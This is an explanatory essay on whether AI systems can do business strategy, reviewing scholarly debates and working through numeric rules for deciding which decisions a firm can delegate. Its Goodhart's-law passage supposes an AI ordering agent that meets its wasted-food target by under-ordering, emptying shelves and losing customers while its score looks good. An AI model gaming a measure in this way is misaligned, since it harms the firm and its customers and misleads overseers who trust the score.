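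*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models the problem formally, and its results suggest that the four are not equally hard for AI. It imagines an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a catalogue of possible business models, perhaps trillions of them, and forecasts what each would earn. It picks one, sees the result and updates its forecasts, but never sees what the others would have earned. Eventually the industry settles into a state where every agent's forecasts are nearly perfect and its choices are the best available if its forecasts are right.

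An agent whose forecasts are accurate may still choose poorly. Suppose it expects €10 million from large out-of-town shops and €7 million from small city ones. The large shops earn €10 million as expected, so it never tries the small ones, which would have earned €15 million, and its forecasts remain accurate. In this model the agents learn to live with competitive recursion, but they lack novelty. A manager can restart the learning by adding a business model that wasn't in the catalogue, though a manager whose firm is already making good money has little reason to. The model assumes, rather than shows, that people can do this and AI can't, and the paper acknowledges that purely human organisations get stuck in the same way. The agents also need many rounds to learn, while the chain will enter Portugal only once.

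### When ideas are cheap

Townsend's article drew a commentary before it reached print. In *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) shift the question to the concept of uncertainty itself. In a later paper in the Journal of Management Studies, *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, two of them, Stratos Ramoglou and Yanto Chandra, explain with Qian Jin how AI could make uncertainty worse. Entrepreneurs used to think of a few ideas and then judge them. AI now supplies any number of ideas, but most aren't real opportunities, and often nobody can be certain which are until someone tries them.

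Suppose a careful entrepreneur approves 80% of ideas that are real opportunities and 10% of those that are not. Given ten ideas, one of them real, she will approve on average 0.8 real ones and 0.9 false ones, so nearly half of the ideas she approves are real. If AI gives her a thousand ideas, five of them real, she will approve on average four real ones and about a hundred false ones, so only 4% of the ideas she approves are real. Her judgment is no worse, but any idea she backs is much more likely to fail.

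Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin therefore recommend that entrepreneurs focus on eliminating bad ideas, using rules of thumb suited to their business. They want people to lead this work because they think people have a more realistic sense than AI of what is possible. They offer little evidence for that, and many confident experts have misjudged which inventions were possible.

The economist Charles Manski makes the disagreement more precise by defining intelligence as the ability to specify a realistic state space. In Savage's small worlds, somebody lists the states before the calculation begins, and Manski's test applies to whoever draws up the list. The list has to include what could really happen, which favours a system that has read about thousands of foreign ventures. It also has to leave out what couldn't, or the important cases get lost among the fanciful ones. The definition doesn't limit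 this ability to people. A firm could test for it by checking whether the events that upset its plans last year were on the list that the system, or the board, had written beforehand.

### A language model in 1633

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue separately that AI predicts from past data, whereas people form theories about what causes what, act on them, and so create new data. They think new knowledge often starts with someone who holds a belief more strongly than the evidence warrants, which a rational forecaster is not supposed to do. They call this gap between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

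Felin and Holweg ask the reader to imagine a language model trained on everything published up to 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. Almost all the astronomy in its training data puts the earth at the centre, supported by Ptolemy's calculations, which predicted the planets' movements well. Copernicus is a fringe author, if he appears at all. The model would therefore call Galileo deluded. It would be more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular among educated people. They argue that the model cannot tell a delusion from an insight ahead of its time, because it rates a claim's truth by how often people have written it.

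The thought experiment assumes that a language model can only count texts, but whether that is true depends on the model. The texts available in 1633 included a report of a test of the rival theories. In 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi had watched Mercury cross the face of the sun on the day that Johannes Kepler had predicted from a sun-centred theory. A system able to compare predictions with observations would have had better evidence than the number of texts on each side.

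Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family of models, called Ranke-4B, on old books and newspapers, with cut-off dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among strategy scholars, Felin argues that such models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and can produce nothing useful about the future. He describes no test of this claim. The Ranke-4B models are also very small by current standards, with about four billion parameters, so their failures would be weak evidence about the systems firms now use.

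### The evidence against flight

Felin and Holweg's longest example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued from data on birds that people would never fly, since no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds and the heaviest ones struggled to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed with him. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed, and the *New York Times* guessed that success might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

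The Wright brothers had read much the same record as LeConte, but they studied why each attempt had failed. They watched how birds positioned their wings to bank and turn, where LeConte had looked at weight. They divided flight into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, which produced data nobody had and showed that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. A grocer who reasons like LeConte would stay at home because most foreign ventures by supermarkets lose money. One who reasons like the Wrights would ask why each venture failed, perhaps because it had too few shops to keep a warehouse busy, and then look for a way to test whether that would happen in Portugal.

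The story is weaker as evidence about people in general. Felin and Holweg concede that they picked a case in which the apparent delusion proved correct, and nobody has counted the inventors whose equally stubborn beliefs were false. They also overstate their case when they write that no rational Bayesian should have believed in flight, because Lilienthal's many successful glides before the crash were also evidence. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out that the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research.

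The Wright brothers could justify their experiments without believing more than the evidence supported. If a wind-tunnel test costs €1,000 and a working aeroplane would be worth €1 million, the test is worth running as long as the chance that it leads to one is above one in a thousand. Someone who thought LeConte was very probably right could still have run it. An AI system that gives a project poor odds can also recommend a cheap test, provided its user asks what is worth trying as well as what will probably happen. The asymmetry between belief and evidence that Felin and Holweg describe may have kept Wilbur Wright going at the risk of his life, but an AI system does not need it to recommend a test.

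Felipe Csaszar, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan, answers Felin and Holweg more directly in Chatterji and colleagues. He argues that people also learn only from past experience, so if learning from the past prevents original thought, it prevents it in people too. He thinks AI can reach new ideas by searching enormous numbers of combinations, by having several agents argue over a plan, and by combining language models with other kinds of predictive model. He compares this to a dishwasher, which cleans plates without imitating a person at a sink.

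Felin and Holweg offer a partial answer based on how children learn to speak. A child hears perhaps 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the large models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion word-pieces, over 350,000 times as many. They argue that people must bring something to the data, since children say things they have never heard after so little exposure. This is persuasive evidence that people learn efficiently, but it doesn't show that a system which needs far more data can never produce anything beyond it.

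Felin's better evidence comes from venture capital, where Bonelli (2025) found that investors who adopted machine learning and similar tools shifted towards start-ups resembling past successes. They got better at predicting ordinary outcomes but backed fewer of the unusual companies that occasionally become enormous. The tools mostly matched patterns in company data, so the finding may not extend to newer systems that can reason through an unfamiliar business. Tournaments in which AI systems forecast the fate of new ventures test that more directly. Still, the study identifies a problem that would not show up in an average accuracy score. If one investment in a hundred returns two hundred times the money and the rest return nothing, a tool that rejects all of them is right 99% of the time, but the fund misses its entire profit.

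### The average answer

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, traces the problem to how language models recombine patterns from their training text. They favour the frequent patterns, so they are very good at stating the centre of opinion on a subject. McBride admits that his name for them, "mean articulation machines", is a less accurate shorthand for "high-frequency-biased text pattern redeployment machines". But his answer to whether they can do strategy is "In many ways, yes."

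The standard view may be very useful to a board that has never opened a shop abroad, but it gives the board less of an advantage because rivals can get the same view. Felin cites a study by Gius (2025) in which disagreement among people judging start-ups was the best predictor of success. A firm won't get this signal by asking one system the same question repeatedly, as Park's 2,000 identical answers show. Still, the standard view depends on the question. McBride describes a prompt as calling up only part of the training text, so a director who asks for the strongest case against Portugal should get the central view from a different body of opinion, though the director has to think of asking.

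### What the new mathematics changes

Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems" is now false as a general statement. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make speeds in the equations become infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of what was new in the solution came from people.

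A result from the following month is better evidence on the 1633 question. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a long list of conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth in running time. Many published results assumed it. Anthropic (October 2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input, which refutes the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's AI had also refuted it, with a computer-checked proof. A machine that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training text would have kept supporting the hypothesis.

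Felin and Holweg could reply that both results follow from axioms in the training data, so the models only recombined what was already there. But by that standard, human mathematicians only recombine too. Felin and Holweg make a stronger argument in a footnote, where they rank formulating a problem above solving one and credit the Wrights with seeing that flight was a problem of lift, propulsion and steering. This argument applies to both results, since people posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the 3-SAT question long before AI answered them.

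How much of this ability a firm can use depends on what happens to the wrong answers. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Its model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). So it made no reported progress on roughly nine problems in ten. This did little harm, because a failed proof wastes only computing time and an expert or a proof-checking program can reject it. OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error that was found within a day.

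Suppose the same model proposed 4,000 foreign ventures for the grocery chain and a tenth of them were brilliant. Trying them all at €50 million each would cost €200 billion. The trials wouldn't even separate the good plans from the bad, since luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. Unlike a proof, which stays correct, a venture that would have worked in March may fail in September because a rival has moved first.

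Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who also took part in the work by Chatterji and colleagues, sees the same difficulty in training. Developers can improve a model by showing it good and bad answers, and past results may provide these for routine choices such as marketing campaigns. She writes that it isn't clear what the correct answers would look like for large decisions where innovation matters. Csaszar proposes making strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn it, but this is a research programme and firms do not yet work this way.

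Given the mathematics, a board can no longer assume that an AI system will suggest only variations on what other retailers have done. An original plan from software deserves the same hearing as one from a colleague, though its originality is not evidence of whether it will work.

Some of that gap can close, because large bets often contain smaller questions that people can check. The Wrights couldn't prove on paper that people would fly, but they could safely measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel. An AI system could similarly divide the Portuguese plan into questions about delivery costs, planning rules, prices and what people will buy from an unfamiliar chain. Both the system and the directors would still have to guess how rivals would react.

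## The argument for delegating wherever results can be measured

A grocery chain can check an AI system's estimate of delivery costs in Portugal within weeks, but it may wait years to learn whether the system was right about the chain's rivals. Felipe Csaszar, who defended AI's originality against Felin and Holweg, thinks firms should decide how much to delegate based on whether they can check the results. In his essay in Chatterji and colleagues, he argues that AI can do strategy if people find a way to score strategic decisions.

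He expects firms to use language models as parts of larger systems, rather than have a chief executive ask a chatbot what to do next. These systems would also draw on the firm's private data, simulate markets and design experiments.

### Three limits on human strategists

Csaszar builds on a school of organisation theory, associated with Herbert Simon and Carnegie Mellon University, that starts from people's limited attention, memory and time to explain how firms make decisions. He thinks AI can relax these limits on representation, search and aggregation.

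Representation is the simplified picture of a problem that people carry in their heads. A director thinking about Portugal might keep five or six factors in mind, while a computer model can track hundreds and how they affect one another.

Search means looking for alternatives. Directors might compare ten plans, while an AI system could generate and score millions of combinations of business model and market. Csaszar cites chess and Go as precedents, because programs for those games combined a fairly rough way of rating positions with a search through billions of moves.

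Choosing from many roughly rated plans can beat choosing from a few carefully rated ones. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of €10 million. Directors who judged ten random plans perfectly and chose the best would gain about €15 million on average. An AI system whose rating errors have a standard deviation of €20 million would gain slightly less on average by choosing its top-rated plan from a thousand, but nearly €22 million by choosing from a million.

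However, the system would score that winning plan at about €109 million, because the top-scoring plan tends to be both good and badly overrated. The calculation also assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. An error about Portuguese planning law would inflate the score of every plan that relies on it, and a longer search would only find more of those plans.

Aggregation combines several opinions into one. Csaszar suggests having one AI agent propose a plan, another criticize it, a third play the competitors and a fourth play the customers, without the awkwardness of contradicting a boss. Averaging ten opinions with independent errors cuts the typical error by about two thirds. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might when all ten agents run on the same model, averaging cuts it by less than a tenth.

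### A score to learn from

A chess program improves because every game has a result. Csaszar calls such a signal a gradient because it shows a learning system which direction is an improvement, and he thinks the lack of one holds AI back in business strategy.

A firm also needs measurable results to recognise a good system. Suppose one system is right in 60% of yes-or-no decisions and another does no better than chance. To have an 80% chance of identifying the better system, with a 5% risk of mistaking one that performs at chance for a good one, a firm needs results from about 150 decisions. The grocery chain's ordering system makes that many within a single aisle, while a chain that entered a new country every three years would need 450 years.

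Csaszar proposes three kinds of test to use before those years have passed. One kind, performance benchmarks, would be standard prediction tasks on cases the system hasn't seen, such as how a share price reacted to a company's announcement or how a product launch turned out. Share prices react quickly, so there are plenty of results to learn from. But share prices reflect what investors expected of a plan, and a system trained on them could learn to please investors without learning what makes money.

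In comparative evaluations, experts would rate AI-written plans against human ones for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and expected value. Csaszar wants the AI plans to beat the human ones, not just match them. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) makes comparisons of this sort and reports that language models can generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The scores are only as good as the experts' judgment, however. Kelvin and Newcomb both doubted that heavier-than-air flight was practical, so a panel that included them would have given low marks to a plan for an aeroplane.

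Capability assessments would resemble a job interview for a chief executive. Testers would examine a system's knowledge of the industry, its appetite for risk, its approach to leadership and its ability to reason about causes. This is close to Knight's solution of judging the person instead of each decision. Someone would still have to use results to show that systems with high scores go on to make better decisions.

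### The causal ladder

In their introduction to the same issue of *Strategy Science*, Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger (2026) separate the reasoning a strategic task demands from the freedom a firm gives AI to carry it out. They point out that the standard levels for self-driving cars combine the two. Their scale for reasoning, the causal ladder, extends the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between noticing patterns, predicting the effects of actions and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

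At the lowest level, which they call analytic–predictive, a firm asks what will happen if a trend continues. It can see that sales are growing and hire more staff without knowing why they are growing.

At the intervention-oriented level, a firm asks what a familiar action would cause. Customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss, but a shop can't tell from that whether putting the two side by side would sell more floss. Csaszar and his co-authors also imagine analysts at the delivery company DoorDash noticing that customers with discount coupons order more. Suppose 40 in every 100 customers with a coupon place an order, compared with 10 in every 100 without one. If the coupons went mostly to regulars, 35 of the 40 might have ordered anyway, and the coupons would have caused five extra orders per 100 customers, not thirty.

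The counterfactual–extrapolative level concerns actions that are new to the firm but have been tried elsewhere. Apple had done well by designing its own phone chips and reasoned that the same approach would improve its laptops. Opening in Portugal belongs at this level because the chain would apply lessons from its home market and other retailers.

At the top level, called model-generative, someone has to construct a new account of how a business could work. The paper's examples are Sam Walton, who arranged Walmart's shops geographically to solve a supply problem, and Steve Jobs, who conceived the Macintosh as an elegant, easy-to-use computer. In the paper's view, AI can help at every level, for example by listing analogies or testing assumptions. People still choose the goals, decide which analogies fit and, at the top level, frame the problem.

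### The delegation ladder

The other ladder follows a strategist's career from junior analyst to chief executive.

| Rung | Human equivalent | What the AI system does | What allows a firm to grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Analyst | Scans markets, summarises rivals' moves, drafts analyses | People can see its errors and correct them |
| Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes options, scenarios and arguments within a frame that people set | People keep the decision and the responsibility |
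| Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions, such as price changes, within explicit limits | Clear goals, frequent results and capped losses, with audits and rules for referring cases upwards |
| Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or carries out mergers, market entries and changes of business model | Stress tests, clear liability, and scorecards that show the board its biases and appetite for risk |

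How much authority an AI system can be given depends on whether the firm can score its decisions credibly and repeatedly, contain or reverse its mistakes, state what a good result is, and assign responsibility for what it does. If these conditions hold, the firm can in theory delegate any degree of authority to a system, whatever its level of reasoning.

From this, Csaszar and his co-authors predict that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, however deep the reasoning the work requires. They compare this to algorithmic trading, where competition soon pushed firms to let machines decide once a measure showed that the machines traded better. They also recall Fred Jelinek of IBM, who joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. They don't know whether AI will gain more freedom by reasoning better about causes or by finding other routes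 to good results, so they keep both ladders.

The grocery chain's tasks could rank in opposite orders on the two ladders. Forecasting how many people will live in a town in 2050 takes only the simplest kind of reasoning, extending a trend, but nobody can score the forecast in time for the score to be useful. Inventing a new kind of ready meal takes more imagination, but an AI system could design fifty, the chain could sell each in five shops for a fortnight, and the losses on the bad ones would be small. On this argument, the chain should give the system more freedom over the meals than over the population forecast.

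*Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) describes how experienced human resources managers at JP Morgan Chase spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job candidates' performance and remove those that were statistically or socially biased. The bank then automated the assessment, hoping to make it fairer, more consistent and faster. Such work can settle which predictors to use, but the results of hiring still can't be measured as fully as those of reordering stock, because the bank doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

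### How likely, and how much it matters

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction, which estimates how likely each outcome is, and judgment, which settles how much each outcome matters. They use "judgment" more narrowly than Foss and Klein do. Machines lower the cost of prediction, which they argue makes human judgment more valuable.

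Suppose the chain loses €100 on each fraudulent online order. If refusing an honest customer costs it €25 in lost trade, it should refuse any order whose chance of fraud is above 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 20%. If refusing an honest customer costs €400, the threshold is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 80%. When the chain knows only that 2% of all orders are fraudulent, it accepts every order in either case, so nobody has to decide which cost is right. Once software can identify an order with a 50% chance of fraud, somebody does have to decide, because the chain should refuse that order if the cost is €25 and accept it if the cost is €400.

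The split fits the condition that a firm must be able to say what a good result is. Someone who has settled on €25 or €400 has stated the goal, and software can apply it to every later order. The split also explains why a good score alone doesn't justify delegation, since a system can predict fraud perfectly and still turn away customers the owners would want to keep. But the method requires a full list of outcomes that people can attach values to, and the chain has no such list for Portugal.

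In Gans's model in *AI as Strategist* (2025), an AI strategist needs the least formal authority where its analysis is demonstrably better, as in fields with plenty of data. Shop managers who have seen a system's forecasts prove accurate for a year will follow them without being ordered to. Directors deciding whether to enter Portugal have no such reason to follow the system, so it would need formal power over them to prevail, but the case for giving it power is weakest in such decisions. According to an article on the same ideas from the Rotman School of Management, the machine's advantage in accuracy is limited to areas where past data exist and patterns persist.

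### Help without a score

Weiser and von Krogh, in a 2023 commentary in the *European Management Review*, suggest that AI could help with five parts of the process when people face radical uncertainty and will make the decision themselves. For the chain, it could scan foreign markets for developments that belong on the board's agenda, and supply context that helps directors define the problem. It could combine existing ideas into new alternatives, such as a partnership with a chain of petrol stations. It could also model scenarios to help the directors choose, and speed up the cycle of experiments.

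This needs no record of past success, because people stay in charge. It corresponds to the two lower rungs of the delegation ladder. The fifth use is the most promising because experiments produce results where there were none. But a firm that can't score its decisions can't easily tell whether the help is improving them. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a trial with 305 MBA students, found that they generated more alternatives with help from a language model. Csaszar and his co-authors summarise another experiment, in which a language model gave people a broader but shallower picture of a strategic problem and no better foresight.

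### Whether measurement reaches beyond risk

Critics can reply that Csaszar has proved less than he set out to. The decisions that a firm can score hundreds of times are mostly ones Knight would have classified as risk, and few people deny that software can handle those. Mari Sako of Oxford, in Chatterji and colleagues, makes a similar point using the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. In an easy task, there is a simple link between an action and a result that someone can observe and measure reliably. Sako thinks that many strategy tasks are hard.

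Csaszar answers that people can move the boundary by building better tests. Simulated markets could supply thousands of results where history supplies one. That would help with some decisions, but a simulation contains only events its builders thought of. Csaszar and his co-authors describe one such test, in which language models ran simulated businesses, but note that it lacked true competition among several players.

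The condition that losses be contained gives advocates of delegation a better reply. A firm doesn't need to know the odds if it knows the most it can lose and can afford to lose it. The chain doesn't know how likely customers are to like a seaweed lasagne, but it can still let software launch one with a budget of €5,000. The case for delegation therefore extends to Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, as long as the limit on losses holds. A budget limits what the software can spend, but it doesn't limit the firm's liability if the lasagne poisons a customer.

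A clean record is also less reassuring than it looks when disasters are rare. If an agent runs for 1,000 nights without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as one in 333 nights, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of 1,000 clean nights. Firms that delegate based on a record need the limit on losses most for events that the record doesn't include.

### When the measure replaces the goal

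Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose the chain scores its ordering agent on wasted food. The agent can cut waste by ordering less, but if the empty shelves drive away 5% of a shop's customers each month, the shop will have only 54% of them left after a year. The agent's sales forecasts may stay accurate throughout, because it keeps learning from the shop's falling sales.

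In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak argues that AI often makes an organisation's decisions less rational even as predictions improve. He thinks this happens because AI succeeds at a narrower task than the organisation needs done, and people mistake that for success at the whole task.

Csaszar and his co-authors accept that finding goals that resist gaming is still a central problem. Defenders of delegation can add that people chase bad targets too, for example when they are paid sales bonuses. But a shop manager who sees regular customers leaving may break the rule, and one who follows it harms only one shop. The agent orders for all 200 shops, so a bad target can harm all of them. The chain could withhold some measures from the agent, such as a yearly survey of customers who have stopped coming, and check whether they improve when the agent's score does. This costs money and slows down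 feedback, and fast feedback was the reason for delegating.

### The same advice for everyone

Csaszar argues that a firm can gain a lasting advantage from AI even if every firm can buy the same AI. He attributes the opposing view to the strategy scholar Jay Barney and his colleagues. In reply, he compares AI to the internet in 1995, when access was spreading to everyone, yet Amazon and Google built lasting advantages because they saw earlier than others what it made possible. Karim Lakhani likewise thinks the advantage goes to firms that learn to use AI well.

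They are probably right that a shared tool can serve unusual firms, though two famous successes are weak evidence about the average firm online in 1995. They do not address the danger that firms following the same advice will make it less valuable to one another, like two supermarkets opening in a town that can support only one. Csaszar's remedy could add to the problem, since shared benchmarks would push competing systems towards the same idea of a good strategy.

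James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who also contributed to the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, found something similar in science. Researchers who adopt AI tools gain more citations, but they study a narrower range of questions and move towards established fields with plenty of data. Evans proposes letting users see AI systems disagree. In his group's experiments, people who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. People who watched AIs with opposing biases argue did better and judged their own accuracy better. A firm could arrange this fairly cheaply, if the systems really differ.

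### Locked in by good times

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, by Nataliia Neshenko and Michael Ryall, presents a harder problem for Csaszar. The agents in its model would pass his tests because they settle into business models whose results they forecast almost perfectly, but they leave better ones untried.

Neshenko and Ryall illustrate this with two firms whose business models differ only in how much they produce. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm makes 22.5 units, the price is 55 and each earns about 1,013. If each makes 30, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If one makes 30 while the other makes 22.5, the first earns 1,125.

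At the start, each firm's AI agent estimates that it will earn 837 by holding back and 778 by making 30, so it holds back. The price is usually 55, which is better than the agent estimated, so its estimate for holding back rises towards 959. It stops short of 1,013 because the agents sometimes observe the wrong price. Its estimate for making 30 stays at 778 because it never tries making 30. The agent scores very well if it is judged on its forecasts for the action it takes.

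The lock-in isn't obviously bad for the firms, because if one moved to 30 the other would probably follow, and both would then earn 900. Their customers lose, since they pay 55 instead of 40.

A manager could break the pattern by looking for a business model that isn't in the agent's catalogue. In Neshenko and Ryall's model, she does so only if

η·δᵈ·(2ω − 1)·s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + φ + η·(1 − δᵈ)·V

Here η is her chance of finding a better model, s the yearly saving from it, and δ the value today of €1 next year. The market takes d years to settle again, and ω is the chance that it returns to its comfortable state instead of turning fiercely competitive. She pays K for the search and expects to lose φ to rivals' retaliation and the disruption. V is the value of carrying on as before.

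Suppose she has an even chance of saving €10 million a year, with δ at 0.9, d at two years and ω at 0.8, and that K and φ are €5 million each. The left side comes to €24.3 million and the right side to €10 million plus 9.5% of V, the value of the present business. She should therefore search if the present business is worth €100 million but not if it is worth €300 million, even though the new idea is the same. The model also implies that firms with cheap capital are more willing to search, because distant savings are worth more to them.

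The effect of V depends on the severe assumption that a firm which finds a better model earns nothing during the two years the market takes to settle. If the firm kept 80% of its profits in that time, the manager of the €300 million business should also search for a better model. A chain that first tried the new model in five shops would keep nearly all of its profits.

Neshenko and Ryall advise firms to let AI update its choices often, while managers review at longer intervals what the catalogue and the measures leave out. They suggest that persistent forecast errors, repeated breaches of limits and outside shocks should prompt a review. But a firm that is already locked in makes accurate forecasts, so forecast errors won't prompt one there. A fixed date would still prompt a review, and so would a rule that the agent must always run a few shops on a plan it doesn't expect to perform best.

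## How to work out which decisions to delegate

A firm that can score a system's decisions still has to judge whether the score is good enough. An ordering agent that gets 4% of orders wrong is worth using if the staff it replaces get 5% wrong, but may not be if they get 1% wrong and each mistake is expensive. A short calculation settles many of these cases, and when it doesn't, it usually shows what the firm would have to find out.

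### Comparing the system with a person

Let p_A be the AI system's error rate and p_H the error rate of the person who would otherwise decide. An error costs the firm L, and the firm can undo a share r of that loss. A human decision also costs c, mostly in working time. If the system decides, the firm expects to lose p_A·L·(1 − r) per decision. If the person decides, it expects to lose p_H·L·(1 − r) and pays c as well. Delegating is cheaper when

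(p_A − p_H)·L·(1 − r) < c

The left side is the extra loss from the system's mistakes, and the right side is what the firm saves by not asking a person. If the system errs less often than the person, the left side is negative and the firm should delegate even if the person's time is free. A system that errs more often can still be worth using if its error rate exceeds the person's by less than c ÷ (L·(1 − r)).

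*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads figures off financial documents. A person should check a field only if q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the chance that the software has read the field correctly, r_H is the chance that the field is still wrong after the check, c is the cost of the check and L is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a check costs €1 and leaves 2% of fields wrong. If a mistake costs €10, a person should check only the fields where q is below 88%, but if it costs €1,000 the threshold rises to 97.9%. A firm that uses one confidence threshold for every field will therefore check too many fields where mistakes cost little or too few where they cost a lot.

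### Three decisions with invented numbers

The figures below for the grocery chain are invented, and another firm's would differ.

| Decision | L | r | p_A | p_H | c | Delegate if p_A is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop's nightly dairy order | €200 | 0.5 | 2–4% | 5% | €6 | 11% |
| One shortlist for a department manager | €20,000 | 0.5 | 5–20% | 12% | €150 | 13.5% |
| Opening in Portugal | No known limit | Unknown | No basis | No basis | €500,000 | No answer |

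A bad dairy order leaves the shelf empty or the milk unsold. The shop recovers half the loss by borrowing stock or marking the milk down, which leaves a loss of €100. A person gets 5% of orders wrong and is paid €6 per order, so each order costs €11 on average. The system gets 2% to 4% wrong, so its orders cost €2 to €4, and delegating saves €7 to €9 per order. A person would be worth paying only if the system got more than 11% of orders wrong, so the chain has no reason to measure the system's error rate more precisely.

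The shortlist is different because the cheaper option depends on where the system's error rate falls within the range. An error here is a shortlist that leads to a bad appointment, and it costs €10,000 because the chain recovers half of the €20,000 by ending the contract early. A recruiter errs 12% of the time and costs €150 per post, for an expected total of €1,350. The system's expected cost per post is €500 if it errs 5% of the time and €2,000 if it errs 20% of the time. It is cheaper than the recruiter if its error rate is below 13.5%.

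So it's worth paying for a trial to measure the error rate. If every rate between 5% and 20% is equally likely, delegating without a trial saves €100 per post on average. Knowing the rate, and delegating only when it's below 13.5%, saves about €241. A trial could therefore be worth at most €141 per post, or about €42,000 a year if the chain fills 300 such posts. For a year, the chain could have the system and a recruiter each draw up a shortlist for every post, then have managers interview everyone on either list without telling them who chose whom. With 300 posts, the measured rate would usually be within four points of the true one. That is close enough to identify a system that errs 8% or 19% of the time. It might not distinguish 13% from 14%, but the wrong choice would then cost only €50 per post. The managers' opinions would still be only a stand-in for how the candidates would have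 done in the job.

The calculation fails for Portugal. Suppose, generously, that the chain could lose no more than €50 million and would recover a tenth of it. If delegating saved €500,000 of directors' and advisers' time, it would be worthwhile only if the system's error rate exceeded the board's by less than about 1.1 percentage points. Nobody could estimate either rate to within fifty percentage points. The chain could also lose more than €50 million, because the venture could start a price war at home.

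### Errors that spread and people who get help

The rule treats every error as equally costly. An empty milk shelf may well cost more than a wasted crate, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for this by assigning separate costs to misses and false alarms, including the reviewer's. It also proves that a firm with limited review time does best to start with the cases where human review is expected to save the most, so each further hour of review is worth less than the last. Both results hold only if the system estimates its own error rate accurately, which is least likely for cases unlike those in its data.

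Errors can also breed more errors. An agent that orders too little milk on Monday records low sales, then forecasts low demand for Tuesday. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one of them, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The cost per action is

(1 − a)·c + a·h·(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the firm should review everything when the harm h is greater than the review cost c, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors spread, it can be best to review only some actions and leave a share a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh) unreviewed. In the paper's example, harm is a third of the review cost and people should review about a fifth of actions, which implies a β of about 1.28. But this saves little: if a review costs €6 and harm is €2, reviewing a fifth costs €4.44 per action, against €4.56 for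 reviewing nothing. If β were 3, the best plan would be to review two thirds of actions, which would cost €5.33 per action, against €8 for reviewing none. A firm should therefore find out how fast errors spread before deciding what share to review.

A firm can also have a person decide with the system's help. If a recruiter who sees the system's ranking errs only 9% of the time, that recruiter costs €1,050 per post, and the system must err less than 10.5% of the time to be worth using alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models why the aided person's advantage over the system can disappear. For example, a recruiter may notice a gap in an applicant's work history, then count it again when the system marks the applicant down for it. In the model, people who make this mistake do worse than the AI alone once its ability passes a certain threshold. That threshold is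 the person's own ability if the two draw on very similar information, and higher if their information differs more. Evidence is needed to tell whether real reviewers add anything.

### When nobody knows the odds

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out a way to choose without settling on one probability. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities, works out each option's expected value under every one of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This is less extreme than judging each option only by its worst possible outcome. It also fits the common preference for betting on red over black in the Ellsberg urn, because a bet on black could have an expected value of zero while a bet on red is always worth a third of the prize.

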